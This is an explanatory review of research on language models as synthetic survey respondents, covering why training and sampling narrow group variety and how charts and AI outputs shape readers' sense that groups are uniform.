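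Which groups models represent most accurately can depend on the task. When Lutz and colleagues gave their models survey questions with fixed answer options, the models' answers were closest to the opinions of real Black Americans and furthest from those of White Americans. Together with the misportrayal of White personas in 2023, this makes it hard to argue that models serve dominant groups best in every respect. The evidence that models make marginalised groups sound more alike comes mainly from free text.

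### What synthetic respondents get right

Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model that Lutz and colleagues tested, was good at picking the majority opinion in a group. But it was worse than random guessing at reproducing the distribution of opinions, because in 88% of cases it gave one answer a probability above 99.9%. If 60% of a group favours a policy, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 100% identifies the majority view but misplaces 40% of the group. Splitting the probability evenly between "yes" and "no" misplaces only 10%, without using any information about the group.

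Knowing the majority view is enough for some purposes. Suchecki and Florès cite a test of synthetic shoppers by Maier and colleagues, covering 57 surveys of personal-care products. The synthetic answers matched people's rankings of the products almost as well as people's own answers would have if they had been surveyed again. Suchecki and Florès also cite C. Wang, who used the same European survey and found that adding a country's name to the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from about zero to 0.52.

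A model might do well on an old survey because its training data included the published results. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled this out by registering their predictions before anyone had answered the questions. They built synthetic versions of 1,271 people who took part in a 2025 survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county, using each person's background and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new in the 2026 survey, and 1,161 residents answered them afterwards.

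Bafna and colleagues ranked the 22 questions by their average answer, how much the answers varied, and the difference between pairs of groups. The table shows how well the model's ranking matched people's, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The last column shows how well two random halves of the human sample agreed, which indicates how reliable the human ranking is.

| Questions ranked by | Model and people | Two halves of the human sample |
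|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |

The model predicted well which questions would divide city from county residents, and fairly well which would divide Black from White residents. It failed to predict which would divide conservatives from liberals, but those groups barely differed on these mostly local questions, so there was little to predict. Its failure to predict variance is more informative, because the ranking by variance in the human answers was very reliable. Overall, the synthetic answers had about 60% of the variance of the human answers.

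These results measure how well a model orders the 22 questions, and a model can get the order roughly right while being badly wrong about one question. For example, GPT-4.1 predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for much less time than White residents, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. In the survey, Black residents kept them open slightly longer.

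## Why language models narrow groups, and what restores variety

Wang and colleagues blamed the sameness of synthetic respondents on training that rewards likely text. The first stage of training does not reward a model for learning a group's most common answer and repeating it, contrary to the simplest version of this explanation.

### What the training loss rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The penalty is cross-entropy, which is log loss extended to more than two outcomes. If a share p of writers choose an option and the model gives it a probability of q, the average penalty is

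−Σ p ln q

where the sum covers all the options. Suppose 60% of a group's members write that they support a policy and 40% write that they oppose it. Predicting 60/40 costs 0.673 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Predicting 50/50 costs 0.693, and predicting 99/1 costs 1.848, because each opponent's answer then adds a penalty of 4.6. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real split, so it does not by itself demand uniform answers.

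A language model is trained to match text, so if outsiders wrote most of the text about a group, the model can reach the lowest possible loss and still misrepresent the group's members.

The same loss has a different effect when each question comes with only one answer. After the first stage, developers usually train the model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. If the example answer to a question is always "support", the loss is 0.511 nats when the model gives that answer a probability of 60% and 0.010 nats when it gives 99%, so training pushes the model toward near-certainty.

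### What later training does

Developers often add preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for the ideal result:

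new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The larger β is, the further the model may move from its starting point. Suppose it starts out answering "support" 60% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer that answer. The usual way of turning comparisons into rewards gives "support" an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β at 1, the model answers "support" 69% of the time. This rises to 92% with β at 5 and 99% with β at 10, even though only 60% of raters prefer that answer.

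Experiments consistently show that later training narrows what models produce, but their results conflict on which step is responsible. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, had models write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. Summaries from the preference-trained model were much more alike in wording and meaning than those from a model with supervised fine-tuning only. The two models' summaries did not differ meaningfully in how often they contradicted each other, and early tests on general instructions also found no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues then strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under the training formula, this should preserve variety, but variety fell, so the formula can't fully explain the narrowing.

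In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed one model through its training and found that the supervised step reduced the variety of its answers. At each stage, the model answered six questions from the World Values Survey under persona prompts based on real people in twelve countries, giving 10,000 answers in all. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. Distance measures how far apart the two sets of answers are on the response scale, so lower is better.

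| Version of the model | Answers matching the real person's | Spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (first stage only) | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After a final reinforcement stage | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Preference-trained version, fine-tuned on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

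Supervised fine-tuning halved the spread of the model's answers, and preference training restored a little of it. The base model's answers were the closest to people's overall, but they varied too much. Ziaei had to prompt the base model in a different format because it isn't built for conversation, and this may explain some of the difference between it and the tuned versions.

Training the model on other questions from the same survey made it more accurate but narrower still. The trained model kept 70% to 87% of the spread in the countries Ziaei classes as Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, but only 11% in Nigeria.

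In *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), three base models and their tuned versions answered 59 questions about economics in their own words, as members of groups such as Democrats or Protestants. The base models' answers were closer to people's in every comparison. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them. The models in Suchecki and Florès's study similarly exaggerated differences between profiles. But the base models were still far from accurate, and on one of the two measures of error they beat an equal split between the answer options in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

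### Sampling settings

A model that has learned a 60/40 split can still give 100 identical answers if its users always take the most likely one. Many researchers do this, partly because it scores well. When 60 of 100 people support a policy, answering "support" for everyone is right 60 times, while drawing answers at random in the correct proportions is right only 52 times on average (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40). Choosing models or settings by accuracy alone therefore favours uniform answers.

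The setting is only part of the problem. When Ziaei drew answers at random from the probabilities of two models fine-tuned on the survey, variety increased only slightly, because the probabilities had become too concentrated. In the model from the table, random drawing changed 3.7% of the answers and raised the spread from 0.50 to 0.51. In the other, it changed 7.1% and raised the spread from 0.62 to 0.65. Ziaei did not test temperatures above 1.0, but Grief-Albert and colleagues ran their tuned models at 1.5, and these still gave much more repetitive answers than the base models.

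More randomness can also produce the wrong kind of variety, in which simulated people change their answers at random rather than hold different opinions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared synthetic respondents with people who had answered the same survey twice, ten days apart. Higher temperatures, instructions to avoid stereotypes and invented life stories all made one model's answers look less stereotyped, but mainly by making each persona inconsistent. A persona's answers on two occasions agreed only 33% to 59% as well as a real person's.

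### Describing a group and speaking for its members

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told language models how often a biased coin lands heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "heads" and "tails" were badly wrong, even though the prompt gave the right figure. The results were much closer to that figure when the models instead stated the probability or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips.

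They then compared the same three methods on survey questions, using groups such as Republicans, women and residents of particular countries. The error below is the share of answers that would have to change to match the real group's distribution of answers.

| Method, using GPT-4 | Error |
|---|---|
| State the percentage for each option | 23% |
| Write out 30 answers | 28% |
| Use the model's probabilities for a single answer | 55% |
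| Give every option an equal share, without a model | 36% |

Five models made errors 9% to 44% larger when they wrote out 30 answers than when they stated the percentages. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by about 12%. The poor result for single answers is more serious, because a synthetic respondent normally gives one answer at a time.

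Narrow answers are therefore weak evidence that a model never learned how much a group varies. Grief-Albert and colleagues' results also suggest that tuning can hide this information without removing it. When the researchers asked for percentages instead of individual answers, the tuned models did better than their base versions in two of the three pairs and about equally well in the third.

Dierking and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon took that side by default. With more training, they stopped taking the other side even when told to, and mostly lost the ability to identify which answer represented it. In one model, a little extra training in identifying the answers raised both abilities from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its default. This quick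 recovery suggests that the model had retained much of the relevant information. However, the prompts for the two tasks were worded alike, so practice on one may simply have carried over to the other.

A researcher can use what the model has learned by asking it what percentage of a group would give each answer, then drawing answers at random from those percentages. This works for a single question, but drawing answers to several questions separately loses the relationship between them. Suppose 60% of a group support each of two policies. With separate draws, about 36% of synthetic respondents will support both, whereas the real figure could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. When Bang and colleagues drew answers separately from the real percentages for each political party, opinions on different issues were only about half as strongly correlated as they are in people.

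The percentages are also only moderately accurate. On two of the three datasets, GPT-4's error was 20%, compared with 25% for people guessing how others had answered. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base social science on such guesses.

### Matching a group without knowing its members

Restoring a group's variety is a different task from predicting what each member will say. Shuffling a model's predictions among the members of a group would leave the average and spread unchanged, but the predictions would no longer provide information about any particular person.

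*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each person's answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it, and measures the two separately, using models from four earlier projects. It also sets up a simple baseline that uses no information about the person and predicts that everyone will give the average answer of the other participants.

In the Twin-2K-500 survey, roughly 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions about themselves. People from the same pool answered new questions in the Megastudy. SocSci210 collects 210 social science experiments, and ANES is a US election survey. Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, but its definition differs between datasets, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

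| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Model's spread relative to people's | Variance in deviations the model accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 0.63 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 0.58 | 5.3% |
| SocSci210, a fine-tuned Qwen model | 71.4 | 73.3 | 0.49 | 1.8% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 0.99 | 10.8% |

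The average answer was more accurate than the model in all four datasets. The comparison slightly favors the average, because calculating it requires human answers, which synthetic respondents are supposed to make unnecessary. The result still shows that a high accuracy score is not evidence that a model has captured anything about individuals.

GPT-3 matched the spread of human answers almost perfectly on the four ANES questions, but it explained only about a tenth of the variance in people's deviations. It is the oldest model in the table and was built before preference training became standard, which fits the finding that base models narrow groups less.

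Twin-2K-500 repeated some questions after about four weeks, which let Ahn and colleagues estimate how much of the variation in people's answers is noise. About 39% of the variance in deviations was noise, and 61% was stable. Only 6 of those 61 points came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers. The other 55 came from people's reactions to particular questions, such as a generally cautious person's fondness for lottery tickets. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of these reactions, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of them.

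Language models may narrow groups partly because personas give them too little information. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 accounted for 0.1% of the variance in deviations with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier answers. An ordinary regression using the same records accounted for 9.0%, so the records contained useful information that GPT-4.1 missed, though the regression could also learn from other participants' answers to the question. A persona's relevance to the question seems to matter more than its length. In Twin-2K-500, the question-specific reactions that the model recovered accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variance on ten questions about government policies, but 0.4 points on 29 others.

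Fine-tuning on human answers is the clearest example of how variety and individual accuracy can move in opposite directions. In the Megastudy, it raised the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human level, which would count as a success in a test for flattening based only on spread. But the model recovered less of people's reactions to particular questions, down from 4.3 percentage points of the variance to 1.7, and the typical error in its averages rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

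### Agents built from interviews

Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to give models enough information by interviewing 1,052 people for two hours each and using the transcripts as personas. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report that the resulting agents reproduced participants' answers to a major US survey 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, give the figure as 83%.

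The score compares the agents' accuracy with people's own consistency over two weeks. If participants repeated 80% of their answers and the agents matched 68%, the score would be 68/80, or 85%. This is a sensible way to allow for noise, but it still gives the agents credit for predicting common answers. When Ahn and colleagues scored Twin-2K-500 in a similar way, the model reached 89% of people's own consistency and the average answer reached 93%. The surveys differ, so Park's agents wouldn't necessarily lose to an average, but we can't tell from the 85% alone how much the interviews revealed about each person. Interviews are also expensive, and representing a group this way requires interviewing enough of its members.

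### Personas with hidden dispositions

Bang and colleagues tried to restore variety without collecting more information about individuals. They started from a fault in ordinary personas, whose opinions match their party's too closely. Across three US surveys and three models, the personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. The newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was the worst, and the spread of opinion within each party was 41% of the human level.

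Political scientists have long found that most people form their opinions issue by issue, and that only those who follow politics closely hold consistently partisan views. Bang and colleagues built this into their personas. A program randomly gives each persona a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and some opinions that depart from the party line. Personas with little interest in politics get more of these opinions. The method then makes each persona's answers more consistent and adjusts the totals to match published results for each party.

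On one survey, the new personas were 95% as consistent as people. Their error in reproducing the correlations between opinions was 1.68, compared with 2.24 to 2.54 for other kinds of persona adjusted to be about as consistent, and 1.10 for a second sample of real people. This is a clear improvement, though only a partial one for GPT-6.1 Sol. The method also relies on political science and real survey totals for how people differ, so the model contributes less of the variety than it might seem. Because the program assigns the dispositions at random, it can make a group more realistic without revealing anything about a particular member.

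### Identity as something that changes

Harry and Feng object to fixed personas of any kind because different situations bring out different identities in the same person, who may be formal at work and relaxed at dinner. They propose that a program first choose which identity a situation activates, and that the model then answer in that identity.

They also prove that a fixed persona, however detailed, cannot reproduce the way a particular person's reactions to situations differ from those of similar people. They assume that the persona contains no information about those differences, so the conclusion is less surprising than it sounds. A persona that included the person's past behaviour in many situations would violate that assumption. Ahn and colleagues' finding that earlier answers predict later ones suggests that such a persona could work.

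Harry and Feng simulated 1,667 Reddit users who had each posted in three different forums, using either fixed personas or changing identities. Stable differences between people accounted for 91% of the variation in expressed personality with fixed personas, 29% with changing identities, and about 1% in real users' posts. The real figure is so low partly because a single post is a noisy measure of personality. Changing identities came closer to it, but neither method captured how particular users changed between forums.

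In the second test, the researchers tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black Americans about advertisements for clinical trials. In the real survey, an advertisement about blood pressure appealed more to people with middling trust in the healthcare system than to people who trusted or distrusted it. The changing identities reproduced the general effect of trust, but matched the direction of only two of the six results that made up the blood pressure pattern. A fixed persona matched five, but matched none after they added one sentence to its prompt, so its earlier success was probably luck.

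Harry and Feng wrote the six identities for this test themselves, including one called "Medical Skeptic". The design lets a person move between categories, but someone still has to decide what the categories are.

### Correcting the results with human answers

Hullman and colleagues recommend correcting a model's estimates without changing the model. Suppose 70% of 10,000 synthetic respondents support a policy. The researcher also surveys 500 real people and finds that 60% of them support it, compared with 70% of their synthetic versions. Subtracting this 10-point difference from the estimate for the 10,000 corrects it to 60%.

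This protects the average from the model's bias, but how much precision it adds depends on how well the model predicts individuals' answers. In the Megastudy, the typical correlation between predicted and real answers to a question was about 0.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of synthetic respondents would make a survey of 500 people only about as precise as a survey of 520.

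## Whether seeing averages makes people think groups are uniform

Even a carefully corrected survey estimate usually reaches readers as a single figure, such as 60% of a group supporting a policy. Readers' conclusions about the group's members then depend partly on what they already believed. People tend to overestimate how alike the members of other groups are, which psychologists call out-group homogeneity. Psychologists were studying this tendency by the early 1980s, long before today's chatbots.

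Holder and Xiong (2022) summarise that research in *Dispersion vs Disparity*. They write that people often explain others' successes and failures by personal qualities, even when the results were obviously outside those people's control. Relatedly, when people notice something bad about one member of another group, they tend to expect it of the rest. More contact with other groups makes people less likely to stereotype them.

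A reader who thinks a group is uniform after looking at a chart may have thought so already. An experiment that randomly assigns which chart each reader sees can show whether the chart contributed.

### Four experiments on charts of unequal outcomes

Holder and Xiong suspected that charts of averages mislead readers. A reader who saw that one group earns less on average would wrongly assume that nearly everyone in it earns less, and then wrongly conclude that something about its members must be the cause. They tested this in four online experiments with workers in the United States.

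Each participant saw one chart comparing an outcome, such as income, across three or four groups, then rated possible explanations for the differences from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Personal explanations were about the group's members, for example that Group A probably works harder than Group D. External explanations were about circumstances, for example that Group A probably works in more expensive restaurants. The charts showed only outcomes, so they supported neither kind of explanation.

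The first experiment used the wages of restaurant waiting staff to compare a bar chart of averages with a jitter plot, which shows a dot for every person as well as the average. The second used household income, literacy scores and life expectancy. It replaced the bars with a dot at each average, in case the shape of the bars had caused the effect. It also added a chart with prediction intervals, which are lines showing the range in which most individuals fall.

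The third experiment compared prediction intervals with confidence intervals, which show how precisely the average is known and are usually much shorter. The fourth compared a jitter plot with 300 dots in every group to one with unequal numbers of dots per group.

| Experiment | Participants | Charts compared | Extra agreement with personal explanations for the first chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 329 | Bars and jitter plot | 7.1 points (0.32 standard deviations) |
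| 2 | 434 | Averages only and prediction intervals | 7.3 points (0.33) |
| 2 | (same) | Averages only and jitter plot | 5.1 points (0.23), not significant |
| 3 | 281 | Confidence intervals and prediction intervals | 5.1 points (0.23) |
| 4 | 266 | Jitter plots with unequal and equal groups | No significant difference |

People who saw charts that hid within-group variation agreed more with personal explanations. The paper's abstract mistakenly reverses this finding, but the results and the conference talk's abstract both match the direction shown in the table.

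The effects are small. With a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, a random person from the higher-rating set gives a higher rating than a random person from the other set only about 58% of the time. The type of explanation made a larger difference than the type of chart. In all four experiments, participants agreed more with external explanations than with personal ones, by 13 to 16 points, although in the third the difference was just short of statistical significance. Still, 38% of participants in the first experiment agreed, on average, with the personal explanations they rated.

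Holder and Xiong found that chart design had no significant effect on agreement with external explanations, which is useful for anyone worried that showing the overlap between groups will make readers overlook discrimination. But ratings of external explanations were also slightly higher for the charts that hid variation, by 3.7 points in the first experiment and 2.8 in the third. The chart's effect on personal explanations was significantly larger than its effect on external ones only in the first experiment. Some of the result may therefore come from readers being more willing to accept any explanation when a gap looks clear-cut.

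### What the chart experiments leave open

Holder and Xiong infer that charts of averages make groups look uniform, and that this leads to personal explanations, but they measured only the explanations. Participants never estimated how much the members of a group differ, and someone could agree that Group A works harder on average while still thinking that its members vary enormously.

The experiments also had no comparison group that saw no chart, so they can't show whether averages strengthened people's belief in personal explanations or whether the dots and prediction intervals weakened a belief they already held. The critics' argument depends on averages having strengthened the belief. If the dots and intervals weakened it instead, that would mean detailed data can correct a human habit.

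Most of the groups were also imaginary. In the first experiment, half the charts labelled the groups with letters and half with the names of racial and ethnic groups. People who saw the racial labels agreed less with both kinds of explanation. They may have recognised that explaining pay by race was unreasonable, or wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Holder and Xiong couldn't tell which, and used only letters in the other three experiments. The results for lettered groups may not carry over to social categories that people already have opinions about.

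In a follow-up study, *Must Be a Tuesday*, Holder and Padilla (2024) returned to real categories, using differences in death rates from heart and liver disease. They compared ordinary bar charts with charts that added a dot for each US state to show how a group's death rate varies. Some charts named racial groups and others used letters. The effect held, and the charts with dots were significantly better at reducing personal explanations for the differences. Both designs increased people's sense of being at risk, their intention to act and their support for public health policies. Viewers from marginalised communities found the charts emotionally taxing.

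The follow-up makes the original finding more credible, but it doesn't isolate the effect of showing variation, because the new charts also had different written notes. Each dot represented a state, so it was itself an average over many people. Such a chart can show that a group's health depends on where its members live, which directly suggests an external cause. Readers could come to favour external explanations for that reason, without changing their minds about how much individuals differ.

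Charts of averages can also reveal unfair treatment. Holder and Xiong describe a bar chart that compared the promotion rates of white men and women of colour at NASA. The disparity shocked the agency's leaders, and the chart helped Christine Darden, an aerodynamics researcher there, and others take on larger roles. A chart of individual careers might have made the gap harder to see.

### Measuring the spread that readers imagine

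Another experiment did ask people how much outcomes vary, though it concerned boulders rather than social groups. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) had participants imagine a contest to slide a boulder across ice. They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Each boulder's slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would beat the standard one only 57% of the time.

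Some participants saw the averages with 95% confidence intervals, and others saw them with 95% prediction intervals. The two are easy to confuse because both look like lines through a dot:

- A prediction interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the average, here 30 metres.
- A confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. With 1,000 slides, it is 15.3/√1,000, or about 0.5 metres, so the interval extends about 1 metre.

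People who saw the confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time. Those who saw prediction intervals said 67%, which is still too high but much closer to the true rate.

In a second experiment with 1,830 participants, Hofman and colleagues asked people to show where 100 slides of each boulder would land by placing 100 balls in a row of bins. Everyone's distributions had roughly the right average. When the difference between the boulders was small, people who had seen confidence intervals produced distributions with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, compared with 17.5 for those who had seen prediction intervals or an animation of individual slides. Although the confidence-interval chart was accurate, the people who saw it imagined only about half the true variance.

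Explaining the difference in words only partly helped. In the first experiment, people who saw confidence intervals offered 80 units of the game's currency for the special boulder, compared with 50 for those who saw prediction intervals. When the caption described both kinds of interval, the offers were 72 and 54, respectively. A player who cared only about expected winnings would have paid 17.5.

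The mistake becomes easier to make as datasets grow. In the earlier example, with two groups averaging 50 and 55 on a test, a study of 100 people per group would give confidence intervals of about 2 points on each side. With 10,000 people per group, the intervals would shrink to 0.2 points. The groups would then look completely separate to anyone who mistook the intervals for the range of scores, even though the scores would overlap as much as before. Systems trained on millions of records can estimate group averages very precisely, so a chart of their estimates with confidence intervals would be easy to misread in this way.

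Readers often have to work out for themselves what an error bar shows. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% had no explanation.

Hofman and colleagues speculated that such charts could reinforce stereotypes by suggesting that every member of one group is superior to every member of another. Holder and Xiong's third experiment was partly a test of this idea, and its result was consistent with it. The two studies make the critics' account plausible. The first shows that a chart can shrink the variation people imagine, and the second shows that a similar change in a chart of social groups increases agreement with personal explanations. But no participant in either study both saw a chart of social groups and estimated the variation within them.

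### When readers see the spread and ignore it

Readers may ignore variation even when a chart shows every individual. In *Visual Comparison of Two Data Sets*, Kramer, Telfer and Towler showed people dot plots of two fictional groups of children, one that drank "Brain Juice" and one that drank water. People who made a single comparison based their judgment of how much the groups differed on the gap between the averages, and the amount of scatter had no effect.

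In a second experiment, each person judged several pairs of groups. Both the gap and the scatter changed from pair to pair, and participants correctly used both. Readers may need to see a tightly packed group and a widely scattered one to make sense of either amount of scatter. News reports and dashboards often show a single comparison, so their readers may not be able to interpret the scatter.

The result is compatible with Holder and Xiong's. Their participants also saw only one chart each, but Holder and Xiong compared charts that showed variation with charts that didn't, while Kramer and colleagues varied the amount of scatter. Seeing dots may remind people that group members differ without helping them judge whether those differences are large or small compared with the gap between the groups.

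Many readers also misunderstand what the bars in a bar chart represent. Wilmer and Kerns (2025), in *The Uniformity Fallacy*, asked people to copy bar charts from psychology textbooks and draw 20 dots for each bar, showing the values that might have produced the average. In 27% of the 520 drawings analysed, which came from 134 people, nearly all the dots were inside the bar, as if its tip marked the highest value rather than the average. An earlier study by the same researchers found this error in about one in five people.

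Someone who makes this mistake and sees bars showing average scores of 50 and 55 for the two groups will think nobody in the lower-scoring group scores above 50. In fact, half of its members do, and 31% score above the other group's average. The groups will therefore seem more different at the high end of the scores than they are.

This reader is wrong about where the lower group's scores fall, but doesn't necessarily think that the members of each group are alike. If they imagine those scores spread evenly from 0 to 50, the standard deviation is about 14, more than the true 10.

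In 35% of the drawings, the dots were spread roughly evenly over their range, without becoming rarer towards the extremes. Wilmer and Kerns call this error the uniformity fallacy and named their paper after it. The term is easy to misinterpret, because "uniform" here describes a flat distribution, not a group whose members are all the same. People who make this error give extreme values too large a share.

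Having studied statistics made little difference to the shape people drew, and more confident people tended to draw flatter distributions. The drawings show that readers often wrongly picture the data behind an average, but their errors don't all make groups seem more uniform.

### What people learn from an AI's answers

AI systems often give people a judgement, a picture or a paragraph instead of a chart. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people pick up a system's errors. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people judged 53% to be sad. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% as sad.

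The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on almost perfect labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels of which 53% were "sad", it answered "sad" every time. If the labels contain nothing else to learn, always giving the more common answer is the most accurate strategy, as it is for a language model judged by how often it matches survey answers.

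New participants then did the same task. On their own, they chose "sad" for 49.9% of the sets. In the following rounds, they gave a first answer for each set before seeing the network's. They chose "sad" in 56.3% of these first answers on average, and in 61.4% in the last round. Since they hadn't yet seen the network's answer for the same faces, they had learned its bias rather than copied individual answers. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

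The AI label had an effect as well as the answers themselves. Participants who disagreed with another person's answer changed their own 11% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot presented people's answers as an AI's, that rose to 32%. The difference supports Kate Crawford's concern that AI judgements carry special authority, at least for quick judgements about blurred differences between faces, but the result doesn't show that people would defer as readily about a group they know well.

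People also learned from accurate systems. In another task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One program overestimated it by about 25 points, and working with that program raised participants' overestimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although the two had equally strong effects. If people learn about social groups in the same way, a system that accurately represented the variety within a group could make its users' beliefs more accurate.

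In their most relevant test, Glickman and Sharot used Stable Diffusion, which creates images from written descriptions. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men, but only 44% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. The images therefore made the occupation look more uniform in both gender and race than it is.

In each trial of the experiment, 100 people saw six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this before and after looking at images. Those who saw the AI's pictures chose White men significantly more often afterwards, while those who saw abstract patterns did not.

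This is good evidence that a narrow set of images can change whom people associate with a job. It is weaker evidence about perceived uniformity, because people were asked to pick the most likely manager. Someone who believed that 40% of managers were White men and that every other group was smaller could reasonably choose the White man every time, just as someone who thought all managers were White men would.

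Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online images amplify gender bias* that people process images faster than text and remember them better, which may make images particularly influential. They conclude that the growing use of images online has made gender bias significantly worse. Like the Stable Diffusion test, this finding concerns which gender people see in a role. A person could picture nurses as women and still think nurses differ widely in their personalities, politics and lives.

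A direct test of whether flattened AI answers make a group seem uniform would need two sets of synthetic respondents with the same average opinion, one as varied as the real group and one much narrower. Participants would read answers from one set and then place 100 members of the group on a scale, as Hofman and colleagues' participants did with boulders. Control participants, who read nothing, would show whether the narrow answers made the group seem more uniform or the varied answers made it seem less so. The study would also need both members of the group and outsiders, because outsiders already see the group as more uniform, an effect known as out-group homogeneity.

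### Thinking that people are alike and becoming more alike

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) argues that people who rely on the same few models will start to write, form opinions and reason in similar ways. This is a separate concern, because it is about how much people actually vary, whereas the chart experiments are about how much readers think they vary. Either could change without the other. For example, a company's employees might all send emails polished by the same chatbot and still know how different their colleagues are.

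Sourati and colleagues' article is an opinion piece that reviews other research, including some experiments. In one, people who used ChatGPT to think of ideas produced more of them, in more detail, but different people's ideas were more alike. In another, people wrote about social media with help from a model that researchers had designed to favour one side. Both their writing and their answers to a later survey of their opinions tended to favour that side.

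Such convergence could even make social categories less noticeable. When language models polish people's writing, an author's gender, age, politics or personality becomes harder to predict from the text. Sourati and colleagues regard this mainly as a loss, because it hides individual voices and can remove early signs of illnesses such as Alzheimer's disease, but they acknowledge that it may also protect people from surveillance and discrimination. Polishing can reduce differences in writing style both between and within groups, leaving readers with less evidence of how individuals differ but also fewer clues about which group a writer belongs to.

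## Whether accurate classification shows that a category is natural

Models can often detect signs of group membership that people miss. Some can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, or a person's sex from a brain scan. Such results could be used to argue that the division between the groups is natural. The argument has two premises: a system can tell the groups apart from raw data about their bodies, and groups that a system can tell apart in this way differ by nature.

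The first premise is often true. The second fails even in simple invented cases.

### Fifty small differences

Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of 50 traits, and the traits are unrelated within each group. On any one trait, the two groups' distributions overlap by 88%, and guessing a person's group from that trait is right only 56% of the time.

A classifier can add the traits together. The gaps between the groups then add up to 50 × 0.3 = 15, while the differences among individuals partly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. On the combined score, the groups are therefore 15/7.1, or 2.1, standard deviations apart. In general, for n traits with a gap of d on each:

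combined gap = d × √n

| Number of traits | Combined gap, in standard deviations | People classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 68% |
| 50 | 2.1 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 93% |
| 200 | 4.2 | 98% |

In every row, about 98% of the variance in each trait is within groups. Adding traits makes the classifier more accurate without increasing the difference between the groups on any single trait.

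High accuracy is also little evidence that a person's traits can be inferred from their group, as essentialism requires. Someone who knows all 50 traits can identify a person's group 86% of the time, but someone who knows only the group can correctly guess which side of the midpoint the person is on for a particular trait just 56% of the time. An average member has 28 traits on the side typical of their own group and 22 on the side typical of the other.

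The example depends on the traits being unrelated. If the differences all ran in the same direction and every pair of traits had a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the same 50 traits would classify only 63% of people correctly. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the groups differ in some large way or in many small, partly independent ways.

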